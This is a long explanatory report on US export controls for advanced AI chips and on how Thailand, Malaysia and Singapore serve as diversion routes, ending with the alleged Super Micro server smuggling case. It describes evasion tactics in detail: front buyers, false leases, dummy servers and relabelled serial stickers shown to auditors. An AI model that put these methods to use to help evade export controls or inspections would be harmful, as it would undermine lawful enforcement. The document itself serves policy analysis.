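# Thailand and Southeast Asia as transshipment hubs for restricted AI chips

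## US export rules for AI chips and how hardware is diverted

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. The trade in diverted chips centres on graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, usually sold eight or more to a server. Since October 2022 the United States has required anyone sending the most powerful of these chips to China to first get a government licence for the sale. Some have still reached China, and US prosecutors and journalists have traced some of the routes through companies in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Much of the public record consists of indictments and press reports, and many of the people named in them deny wrongdoing.

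US export controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Washington's stated reason for the controls is military. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), repeats the argument US officials first made in 2022 that China uses such chips to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The October 2023 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) adds that AI models trained on the chips can help design and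 operate weapons and surveillance tools. Because the same server can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, BIS controls chips by their performance, their destination and who owns the buyer, rather than relying on the buyer's stated purpose alone.

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. It also restricted the machinery Chinese firms could use to make such chips. The rule covered chips that met thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon released versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with the same computing power but a slower connection. The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, dropped the connection-speed test.

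It also extended the licence requirement to most of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are EAR lists of countries that raise national security, missile or arms-embargo concerns. China is in D:5. Officials would presume approval for most buyers in the added countries, and denial for D:5 and Macau. In its 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it widened the scope in response to Chinese efforts to obtain chips through transshipment and diversion, and to use data centres abroad.

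Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore are in none of the three groups. A Thai-owned company could therefore buy restricted servers for its own use without a US licence until BIS added the three countries, along with Indonesia and Brazil, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, would have closed the gap earlier, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

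A separate ownership test applies everywhere outside the United States. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) summarises BIS guidance of June 2026, under which a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), and stayed in force after the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Since it took effect, a seller has needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur but not the Malaysian-owned firm next door. This gives Chinese buyers an obvious reason to find or set up a local company whose papers show no Chinese parent.

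### Total processing performance

BIS decides which chips are powerful enough to control mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of these. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. In practice, then, TPP is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length.

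Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, shows how total processing performance (TPP) is calculated and why the advertised speed can't be used directly. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The rule counts only performance without sparsity, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists as half the advertised figure, about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8, the bit length, gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits, the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same.

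The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the control threshold of 4,800. A second threshold covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. Without it, a manufacturer could split one controlled chip into several uncontrolled ones.

### Why the rules follow the chip abroad

A US licence requirement can still apply after the first sale. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, re-exports and in-country transfers. A re-export sends a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, for example from Thailand to China. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one country. A company in Bangkok would therefore need a licence to hand a controlled server to a Chinese-owned firm in the same building.

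Most Nvidia chips have never been in the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and other companies build them into servers, often in Asia. The foreign direct product rule brings these goods under the EAR. It covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and tools, so in practice the rule covers any Nvidia chip. BIS extended it to more countries in 2023, and according to Morrison Foerster the version now in force applies worldwide.

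A company in Singapore that re-exports a restricted server to China without a US licence breaks US law even if it breaks no Singaporean law. US authorities can charge its managers, or BIS can put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that suppliers may not serve without a licence. But US authorities cannot search the company's warehouse unless the local government agrees.

### The H200 and the lawful route to China

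In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a lawful route for some of the chips it had been keeping out of China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which the chip reads its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Its two examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800.

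An applicant for an export license must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers. The seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network.

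Under the January rule, chips at or above either limit still faced presumed denial, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200. The new route also covered only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so traders in Southeast Asia could not use it. An H200 re-exported from Malaysia to Shenzhen still faced presumed denial, as did one sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

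On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The committee also alleged that some of Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to handle the sales. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the total does not show how many chips were delivered.

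Deliveries seem to have been small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also issues its own import licences, and the first chips imported under them, a limited number, did not reach ByteDance and Tencent until August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

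Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced on 17 November that the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Under the sales arrangement, the chips had passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. As of early December 2026, the case-by-case policy still stands, although Nvidia has withdrawn the best-known chip it covers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees no need to tighten the policy, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify about the exports before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

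### How a diversion runs

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. Usually, the item is delivered to a declared buyer in a third country, changes custody and is then shipped onward.

The buyer is a company with an address, and apparently an owner, outside the D:5 countries. It orders servers from a manufacturer or distributor and states that it will use them itself or rent out their computing power. The seller is responsible for checking this. The 2025 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists warning signs, including a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, a company with almost no online presence, an address shared with a blacklisted party, and a buyer that will not disclose where its parent company is headquartered. BIS also advises sellers to check when the customer was founded and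 to obtain a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use.

BIS considers a delivery of servers suspicious if the recipient is a freight forwarder, a virtual office or a private home. If the address is a data centre, the seller should ask the operator to confirm in writing that the customer may run equipment there and that the building has enough power, cooling and space. BIS considers site visits or independent auditors better still. US officials can also make an end-use check, which is a visit to confirm that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork, but a visit proves only where the servers were that day.

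Export controls are weakest when the hardware changes hands. The declared buyer sells, lends or hands it to an intermediary, a company that buys or handles it on the way to the real user. Whoever makes the transfer is legally responsible for establishing whether the new user needs a licence, but in a deliberate scheme that is the party breaking the rule. BIS suggests that sellers make customers promise to pass the EAR's conditions on to the next holder, but a manufacturer in California or Taiwan has little way to check whether they keep that promise.

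The final step is shipping the servers to China, which requires the re-exporter to hold a BIS licence. A freight company may not carry goods it knows are moving in violation of the EAR. Customs officers at the port apply their own country's law, and whether that law covers AI chips depends on the country.

Most of these checks depend on documents that the buyer supplies, and much of the BIS guidance is advisory. The guidance has force because the EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and allows that awareness to be inferred from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. If a seller ignores a series of warning signs, prosecutors may later cite them in an indictment.

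### Transshipment, diversion and remote access

Transshipment is the movement of goods through an intermediate country on the way to their destination. Most of it is ordinary trade. For example, a server can legally pass through Singapore on its way to a bank in Australia. Transshipment is unlawful only if it violates export controls, so large shipments through a port are weak evidence of smuggling without evidence of where the goods ended up.

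With remote access, the chips stay in a data centre outside China, for example in Malaysia, and a Chinese company rents computing power there and uses them over a network. Before November 2026, the EAR contained no general licence requirement for this. The Bureau of Industry and Security had warned in 2025 that a licence could be necessary if a supplier knew the chips would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule goes further and requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters. A Chinese firm that trained a model on restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 may have smuggled them, bought them from a smuggler or rented them legally, and nobody can tell which from the model alone.

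## Why the region's data centres and trade networks suit intermediaries

Anyone who wants to divert AI servers needs a believable reason to order them and a cheap way to ship them onward, and Southeast Asia offers both. Developers are building data centres there so quickly that large orders from unknown companies look ordinary, and the region's ports, airports and electronics factories have for decades handled goods bound for other countries.

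### Thailand's data-centre boom

Thailand's Board of Investment (BOI), which grants tax breaks to favoured industries, publishes most of the available figures. In 2025 it received applications for 151 digital projects worth 746 billion baht (about $23 billion), most of it for data centres, according to The Nation's *Data centres drive BOI surge as 2025 investment value hits Bt1.876trn* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it received applications for 139 more, worth 1.17 trillion baht, according to a BOI statement that the Thai press-release site newswit carried in October 2026.

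These figures are for applications, though the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Data Center Investments under Thailand's Updated Incentive Criteria* (2026) presents the 2025 figure as approvals. Actual spending is far lower. Digital companies with BOI support spent 64 billion baht in the third quarter of 2026, according to a second BOI statement, which newswit carried in November. That was more than seven times the amount a year earlier, but about one-eighteenth of what companies had applied to invest since January.

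TikTok dominates the investment totals. Its Thai subsidiary applied in early 2026 to invest 842 billion baht, according to Rattanarojmongkol (2026) in *Monthly Deep Dive #08*. Thailand's Board of Investment (BOI) has since approved six projects worth 958 billion baht in total, the largest of which is a TikTok expansion, according to Peck in *Thailand approves $29bn data centre investment wave*. The local projects are much smaller. The Nation's *BOI approves THB 96bn data centre investments for digital hub status* (2026) lists three from the Thai group True, with a combined computing load of 223 megawatts, and two from a venture of the Thai companies Gulf and AIS with Singapore's Singtel. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also investing in Thailand.

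The official totals are hard to reconcile. Stan (2026), in *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running*, gives 886 billion baht for 88 AI and data-centre projects approved in the first half of 2026. In August, the BOI counted 42 data centres promoted since 2024, with 3,400 MW of computing load and a value of just over 750 billion baht (Bangkokbiznews, *ไทยเร่งจัดสมดุลลงทุน Data center รีเซ็ตเกณฑ์ใหม่ ยึดผลประโยชน์ประเทศ*, 2026). TikTok's application alone is worth more than that total, so the August count evidently leaves it out.

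Of those 42 projects, 15 have Thai parent companies, 10 Chinese and 5 American. The BOI calls this mix diverse, but it is much less so by value. *Thailand's Data Centre Rush* (Durongkaveroj and Jatusripitak, 2026) concludes that Chinese capital dominates, whether invested directly or through Singapore and Hong Kong. Singapore was the largest listed source of foreign applications in 2025, but the BOI's secretary-general, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, attributed the jump to large projects with Chinese, Japanese and American parents. The US ownership test depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a seller that checks only where its customer is registered will miss some customers with Chinese parents.

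### Johor and the rest of Malaysia

Malaysia's boom is further along. Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had 94 MW of working data-centre capacity in 2023 and 1,110 MW by mid-2026. Another 602 MW was under construction and 2,486 MW planned, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reported by Yaacob (2026) in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*. Malaysia as a whole had 1,039 MW under construction and Thailand had 859 MW. Together, the two countries account for about 40% of the 4.8 GW that Foo (2026) reports is being built across the Asia-Pacific region in *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*.

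Specialists disagree about how much data centre capacity is under construction. The consultancy JLL counted 1,800 MW in Johor in April 2026, three times the figure Cushman & Wakefield gave a few months later, according to *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong, 2026). Definitions may explain part of the gap, since Cushman & Wakefield counts a project only once work has begun on the site and the developer has announced an opening date.

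Singapore banned new large data centres from 2019 to 2022, which pushed much of this building over the border to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had cheap power, ample water and quick access to Singapore's undersea cables. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional economic research body AMRO, adds that both American and Chinese investors regard Malaysia as neutral. The law firm Pinsent Masons names TikTok, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies investing in Johor, which has 76 of Malaysia's 187 operating and planned data centres. Alibaba's cloud division has also opened there, as has DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS.

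### Tax, land and power

Thailand exempts efficient data centres from corporate income tax for eight years and others for five, up to the value of the investment. Since February 2026, operators have also had to train Thai workers and support local suppliers. In Malaysia, a new company can choose between an allowance worth 60% or 100% of its capital spending and a reduced tax rate of 10% or 15%. The exact terms depend on conditions such as local hiring. Malaysia may also waive import duties. By checking these conditions, a tax office can confirm that a data centre is efficient and employs local people, but it learns little about whose chips are inside.

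Land in Johor is no longer especially cheap. Three sales to data-centre developers in the second quarter of 2026 worked out at $1.4 million to $1.7 million an acre. In Thailand, electricity is scarce. According to The Nation, the country's energy council decided in November 2025 to let the state generator sell directly to data centres that need at least 200 MW.

Johor has since tightened its efficiency standards, and Thailand now requires a bond of 4.5 million baht for each megawatt a developer reserves. The bond for a 100 MW project would be 450 million baht, while the Thailand Development Research Institute estimates that building one costs about 33 billion baht. The bond may discourage speculators but would hardly deter a well-funded buyer.

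### How a building boom gives cover

Many of the warning signs US officials ask sellers to look for also describe honest customers in the region. One is a buyer that purchased no advanced chips before October 2022. Johor had almost no data centres then, so most operators there would match that description. Another is a recently founded company, but developers routinely set up a new company for each site. For example, the Johor land buyers include DayOne Data Centers Malaysia III and KNBDC Malaysia Five, and the BOI approved a project by GSA Data Centre 05 in January. A seller that rejected every customer with a short history and a generic name would lose a good deal of lawful business.

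Large orders of AI servers don't stand out much among the region's data centre projects. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need about 10 MW before cooling. At roughly $300,000 each, they would cost $300 million, which is unremarkable for a data centre but would be a huge purchase for a trading company. The six projects that have sought permission in Bangkok need between 9 and 23 MW each, according to The Nation's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026). In Johor, 10 MW is less than 1% of the capacity already running.

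Often, one company also owns the building while another owns the servers. The BOI's 42 projects come to about 220 million baht, or $7 million, per megawatt. The research group Epoch AI estimates the cost of one Johor campus, including its chips, at $38 million per megawatt. The projects differ in design and location, but a gap that wide suggests the BOI's figures mostly cover buildings, power and cooling. If so, the official record of an investment may leave out the chips that an intermediary would want to resell.

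Until recently, Thailand had no complete list of its data centres. In September 2026, officials needed information from 16 government agencies to establish that 35 were running, 49 were under construction and 117 were waiting for permits. Only 11 of the 35 had BOI support. Some operators had registered their data centres as other kinds of business, including warehousing. The Nation's *Thailand tackles data centre loopholes amid divided views* (2026) explains that no single permit proves a project has every approval it needs, because separate agencies handle construction, electricity, investment and telecommunications.

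The count came from a public dispute over water, power and safety, not chips. Early reports described an order to stop work on the 49 unfinished projects. A senior official later told the news agency AFP that the government had asked developers to consider a voluntary pause, according to EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026). A minister has proposed a central dashboard showing each project's location, status, water and power supply, and planning requirements, but this information would not help anyone trace a server.

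Satellite pictures have similar limits. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that a DayOne campus in Johor has 473 MW of computing load and the equivalent of 584,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI bases this on satellite and drone images, the amount of cooling equipment, company statements and assumptions about which chips were available. It lists the owner of the chips as unknown. About half of the estimated computing power is in four buildings that looked nearly finished in April. Epoch AI counts them as operating from October, allowing three months to complete them and three more to reach full capacity. The estimate is careful and gives a good idea of what the campus could hold, but it cannot establish that any particular shipment of servers arrived.

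### What an inspection could settle

Most of this investment is legitimate, including Microsoft's and Google's, and intermediaries account for a small part of the region's demand by any plausible estimate. Customers in Johor are taking space as fast as developers finish it. Only 0.7% of the space for rent there is vacant, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

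A working data centre is also easier to inspect than most places where smuggled goods might be. It has a fixed location, guards and entry logs, and each server has a serial number that an inspector can compare with the invoice. If a company claims to be running 1,000 busy H100 servers at a site but they are really in Shenzhen, the site should also be using up to 10 MW less power than expected. Johor now requires data centres to use a minimum share of the power they reserve, which makes a largely empty one expensive to keep.

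A data-centre boom offers much better cover for buying servers than for pretending to run them. The cover works best before there is a working data centre to visit, because the buyer can say that construction is late and the servers are in storage. In Thailand this will often be true of honest buyers too. In Bangkok 23.3% of rentable data-centre space is vacant, so a newcomer could also plausibly claim to have found space for several hundred servers at short notice. The same claim would be less plausible in Johor and ought to be checked with the landlord.

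All of this depends on an inspection, for which US officials need the host government's consent and a list of serial numbers from the seller. Officials who count the servers still cannot see who is renting the chips over a network.

### Ports, free zones and server factories

AI servers are unusually easy to route through an extra country because they are worth so much for their weight. A DGX H100 weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $300,000 it is worth more than $2,000 a kilogram. Air freight within Asia usually costs a few dollars a kilogram, so an extra stop in Bangkok or Singapore adds well under 1% to the price. A hundred servers, which contain 800 chips, weigh about 13 tonnes before packing, and one cargo plane could carry several such loads.

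The routes are short and busy. Flights to Hong Kong take under three hours from Bangkok and about four from Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing since December 2020, so a delivery there needs the same licence as one to Shenzhen. Trucks can drive from northern Thailand through Laos to Yunnan in southern China, and need only cross a bridge between Singapore and Johor.

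Singapore's port handled about 41 million standard containers in 2024, most of them in transit to other ports, and its airport handled about 2 million tonnes of cargo. Tanjung Pelepas, a port in Johor, handled another 12 million containers. A few pallets of servers do not stand out in that much traffic. Customs officers use paperwork and tips to decide which shipments to open, and the paperwork for a diverted server can be accurate about everything except its final user.

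Free-trade zones, which are fenced areas at ports, airports and industrial estates, add some convenience by letting traders store, repack and resell goods without formally importing them. Their tax advantage for servers is limited because the countries in question already charge no import duty on most computer equipment under a World Trade Organization agreement. But a trader in a Singapore zone avoids having to pay 9% goods and services tax up front ($2.7 million on a $30 million consignment) and reclaim it later.

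Being able to create new paperwork probably matters more to an intermediary. A reseller in the zone can issue a new invoice and book a new carrier. That carrier then sees the reseller as the sender and may never learn who made the original sale. Export controls still apply inside the zones, and Singapore and Malaysia both have strategic trade laws that cover goods in transit, but officials can enforce these rules only if they know what a shipment contains.

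Factories in the region also build servers, so companies have legitimate reasons to export finished machines. The American company Supermicro and Taiwan's Wiwynn make server racks in Malaysia, according to AMRO, though Malaysian data centres still import large numbers of them. In Thailand, the contract manufacturer Celestica has applied for BOI support to make AI servers. A truckload of servers leaving an industrial estate in Penang or Chonburi could be a factory's ordinary output, a return for repair or a diverted order. Local workers also know how to take servers apart and repack them, which is useful in all three cases.

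### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, some US politicians and commentators pointed to Nvidia's sales in Singapore as a sign of smuggling. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18% of its total, to Singapore. The country has six million people and strict limits on new data centres, so it could not have installed that many chips.

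Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing address, so the revenue it recorded for Singapore didn't show how many chips were shipped there. The company said in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing while the products almost always went elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries made up less than 1% and went mainly to large companies and the government.

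Multinationals commonly place orders through a subsidiary in one country and have the goods shipped to another. An American cloud company might, for example, order servers through its Singapore subsidiary and have a factory in Taiwan send them straight to Malaysia. In August 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter came from customers based in the United States.

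This refutes the claim that $23.7 billion of chips passed through Singapore on their way to China, but diversion on a smaller scale is still possible. One per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year was $1.3 billion, enough to buy more than 4,000 eight-chip servers. "Elsewhere" also includes Malaysia and Thailand. If a dishonest buyer in Singapore has its servers delivered to Johor, they will not be counted among Singapore's deliveries, and the sale will look the same in Nvidia's accounts as an honest one.

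### What trade statistics record

Customs statistics track goods rather than bills, but their product categories are broad. Most countries use the same six-digit product codes, and an AI server usually falls under 8471.50, which also covers ordinary servers and desktop computers. Boards that carry GPUs often go under 8473.30, along with many other computer parts. A jump in imports from Taiwan under these codes is a reasonable sign that AI servers are arriving, but it doesn't show how many restricted chips they contain.

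Data on transit trade are even less complete. Singapore reports re-exports separately from goods made locally, and re-exports are more than half of its total exports, but it leaves out goods that only change ships or planes there under a single transport document covering the whole journey. A larger problem is that all these figures come from traders' own declarations. Suppose a Malaysian company imports $100 million of servers from Taiwan, and both countries record the sale correctly. If the company then sends half of them to China labelled as something else, the server statistics will show $100 million going into Malaysia and none coming out.

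Analysts can compare chip imports with the data-centre capacity available to house them, but the margin of error is large. Johor added at least 212 MW of working capacity in the first half of 2026, enough for about 20,000 H100 servers worth roughly $6 billion. Customers might instead have installed newer, more expensive chips, or none at all. A 5% error in such an estimate is $300 million, which would hide a very large smuggling operation.

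### The five countries compared

The capacity figures below are mostly Cushman & Wakefield's for mid-2026. Several of the cases are allegations that no court has yet decided.

| Country | Data-centre capacity | Role in the server trade | Main public diversion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 859 MW under construction | Growing electronics assembly; road link to China through Laos | Alleged resale of Super Micro servers through a Bangkok company; 2025 US indictment over chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia |
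| Malaysia | 1,110 MW running in Johor; 1,039 MW under construction nationally | Server assembly; receives equipment ordered through Singapore | Same 2025 indictment; alleged onward destination in Singapore's fraud case |
| Singapore | 1,118 MW running | Billing centre, container port and air-freight hub | Fraud charges over Nvidia servers; investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed |
| Indonesia | Part of 484 MW under construction outside Malaysia and Thailand | Mainly a buyer; Batam, an island near Singapore, is growing | None of the main cases |
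| Vietnam | Part of the same 484 MW | Electronics assembly; land border with China | None of the main cases |

Until November 2026, sellers needed no US licence to send restricted chips to locally owned buyers in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, which probably did more to attract intermediaries than any port or tax break. Vietnam is in Country Group D:1, and sellers have needed a licence to send the chips there since November 2023. On logistics alone, Vietnam should be the obvious route, because it is closer to China than the other countries and has plenty of electronics factories. Indonesia was as open as Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore but has produced no comparable case. It may have had less equipment to divert, or investigators may not have looked as hard.

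## Super Micro servers sold through a company in Bangkok

The largest US AI chip smuggling case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer also known as Supermicro. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men connected with the company of conspiring to send servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors called the buyer only "Company-1". According to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), it is OBON, a Bangkok company with a central role in Thailand's national AI effort.

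One of the three men, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty. Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, and Ruei-Tsang Chang is at large. Neither Super Micro nor OBON is a defendant.

### The charges and the sums

Liaw, who goes by Wally, co-founded Super Micro in 1993, joined its board in 2023 and was its senior vice-president for business development. Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office. Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

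In March prosecutors charged each man with three conspiracies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. "Defraud" here includes using deceit to obstruct a government agency's work, so a lie to an export officer can qualify even if nobody loses money.

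Under the 2018 Act, prosecutors must also prove that a defendant acted wilfully. Liaw's knowledge of the servers' destination is therefore likely to matter more at his trial than the destination itself.

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, a total that press reports often misreport as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted at least $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only those weeks and only servers assembled in the United States. If the charges are accurate, the value of all the diverted servers lies somewhere between the two figures.

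At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight H100 chips, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers and $2.5 billion about 8,300. The real numbers are probably lower, because the charges also cover servers with Nvidia's newer B200, which cost more. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with an FBI official's reference to "hundreds of servers" when announcing the case. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out thousands of replicas in place of servers that were already gone, which suggests a total above the lower estimate.

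### The alleged route

The scheme began around October 2023, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule that ended sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China.

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 what to order. In an ordinary sale, the customer decides what it needs and then approaches the manufacturer. The group allegedly used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers Company-1 should buy and where in China to send them.

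Many of the servers were assembled in the United States. Super Micro shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. There, prosecutors allege, a logistics firm moved the servers from Super Micro's packaging into unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The U.S. Department of Justice did not say in its announcement whether they left by air, sea or road. Without packaging, 1,700 servers weigh about 220 tonnes, or two to three loads for a large cargo plane.

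On paper, the servers could legally go as far as Company-1 without a licence. Super Micro has factories in Taiwan, so shipping through there was ordinary, and sellers did not then need US permission to supply a locally owned company in Thailand. But US rules treat goods that pass through one country on the way to another as an export to the final destination. If people at the manufacturer know before a server leaves California that it will end up in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence from the start. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro held one.

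Prosecutors allege that the false paperwork was meant first to deceive Super Micro. Nvidia's chips were scarce, and the manufacturer had to approve each customer's allocation. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared records stating that Company-1 would use the servers itself, so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the orders.

### Five interventions in fourteen months

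Super Micro's compliance team or US officials intervened five times over Company-1 between October 2024 and December 2025. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting on the indictment, gives the fullest account of the dates.

Company-1 brought Super Micro nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2024, about 2% of Super Micro's sales. It was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. The sudden growth prompted Super Micro's compliance team to audit Company-1 and pause shipments in October 2024.

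Shipments later resumed. Prosecutors attribute this to steps Liaw and Chang allegedly took to get such holds lifted and to weaken the audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases. The summary links these tactics to the audits in general rather than to a single date.

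The leases were meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Eight thousand H100 servers draw about 80 MW before cooling, more than three times as much as the largest project seeking permission in Bangkok in 2026. Housing even a fraction of that many servers would have made Company-1 one of the largest data-centre tenants in Thailand, which the landlord or the electricity utility could have confirmed or denied.

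In April 2025, the compliance team paused shipments again but soon lifted the hold. The defendants then allegedly diverted $510 million of servers to China in late April and early May. That was perhaps seven times the average weekly rate of Company-1's purchases, which was about $24 million over two years.

The AI Diffusion Rule, later scrapped, readily explains the timing, because it would have required sellers to have a licence for Thailand from 15 May. Honest buyers across the region had the same reason to hurry, so a surge in orders that month would not have looked odd by itself. But this surge came from a customer that Super Micro had already stopped twice, and a hold until mid-May would have caught much of it.

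In August 2025, Super Micro ordered another review, and this time auditors inspected the hardware in person. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the auditors saw non-working "dummy" servers in warehouses Company-1 had rented. Company-1 also paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors during the visit.

Replica servers are easier to pass off in a warehouse, since nobody expects stored equipment to be switched on. An auditor who counts boxes and reads labels can confirm only that the right number of labelled boxes is present. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have been a much better test. Whether the auditors tried this, and what they reported, will presumably come out at trial.

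Several days after the August visit, BIS asked for all shipments to Company-1 to stop. The request was still in force when the grand jury returned the indictment in March 2026. None of the earlier holds had lasted, and this one may have lasted because nobody in Super Micro's sales organisation could lift it. When BIS made the request, however, the diversions of April and May were already over, and most of the $2.5 billion had probably been spent.

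In December 2025, the Commerce Department inspected the servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing, a type of end-use check called a post-shipment verification. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for the visit, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

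The December visit should not be counted as a failure like the others. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and the Justice Department published stills from the footage three months later. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, but their description leaves open whether it fooled anyone. BIS had been blocking shipments for about four months by then and had good reason to be suspicious.

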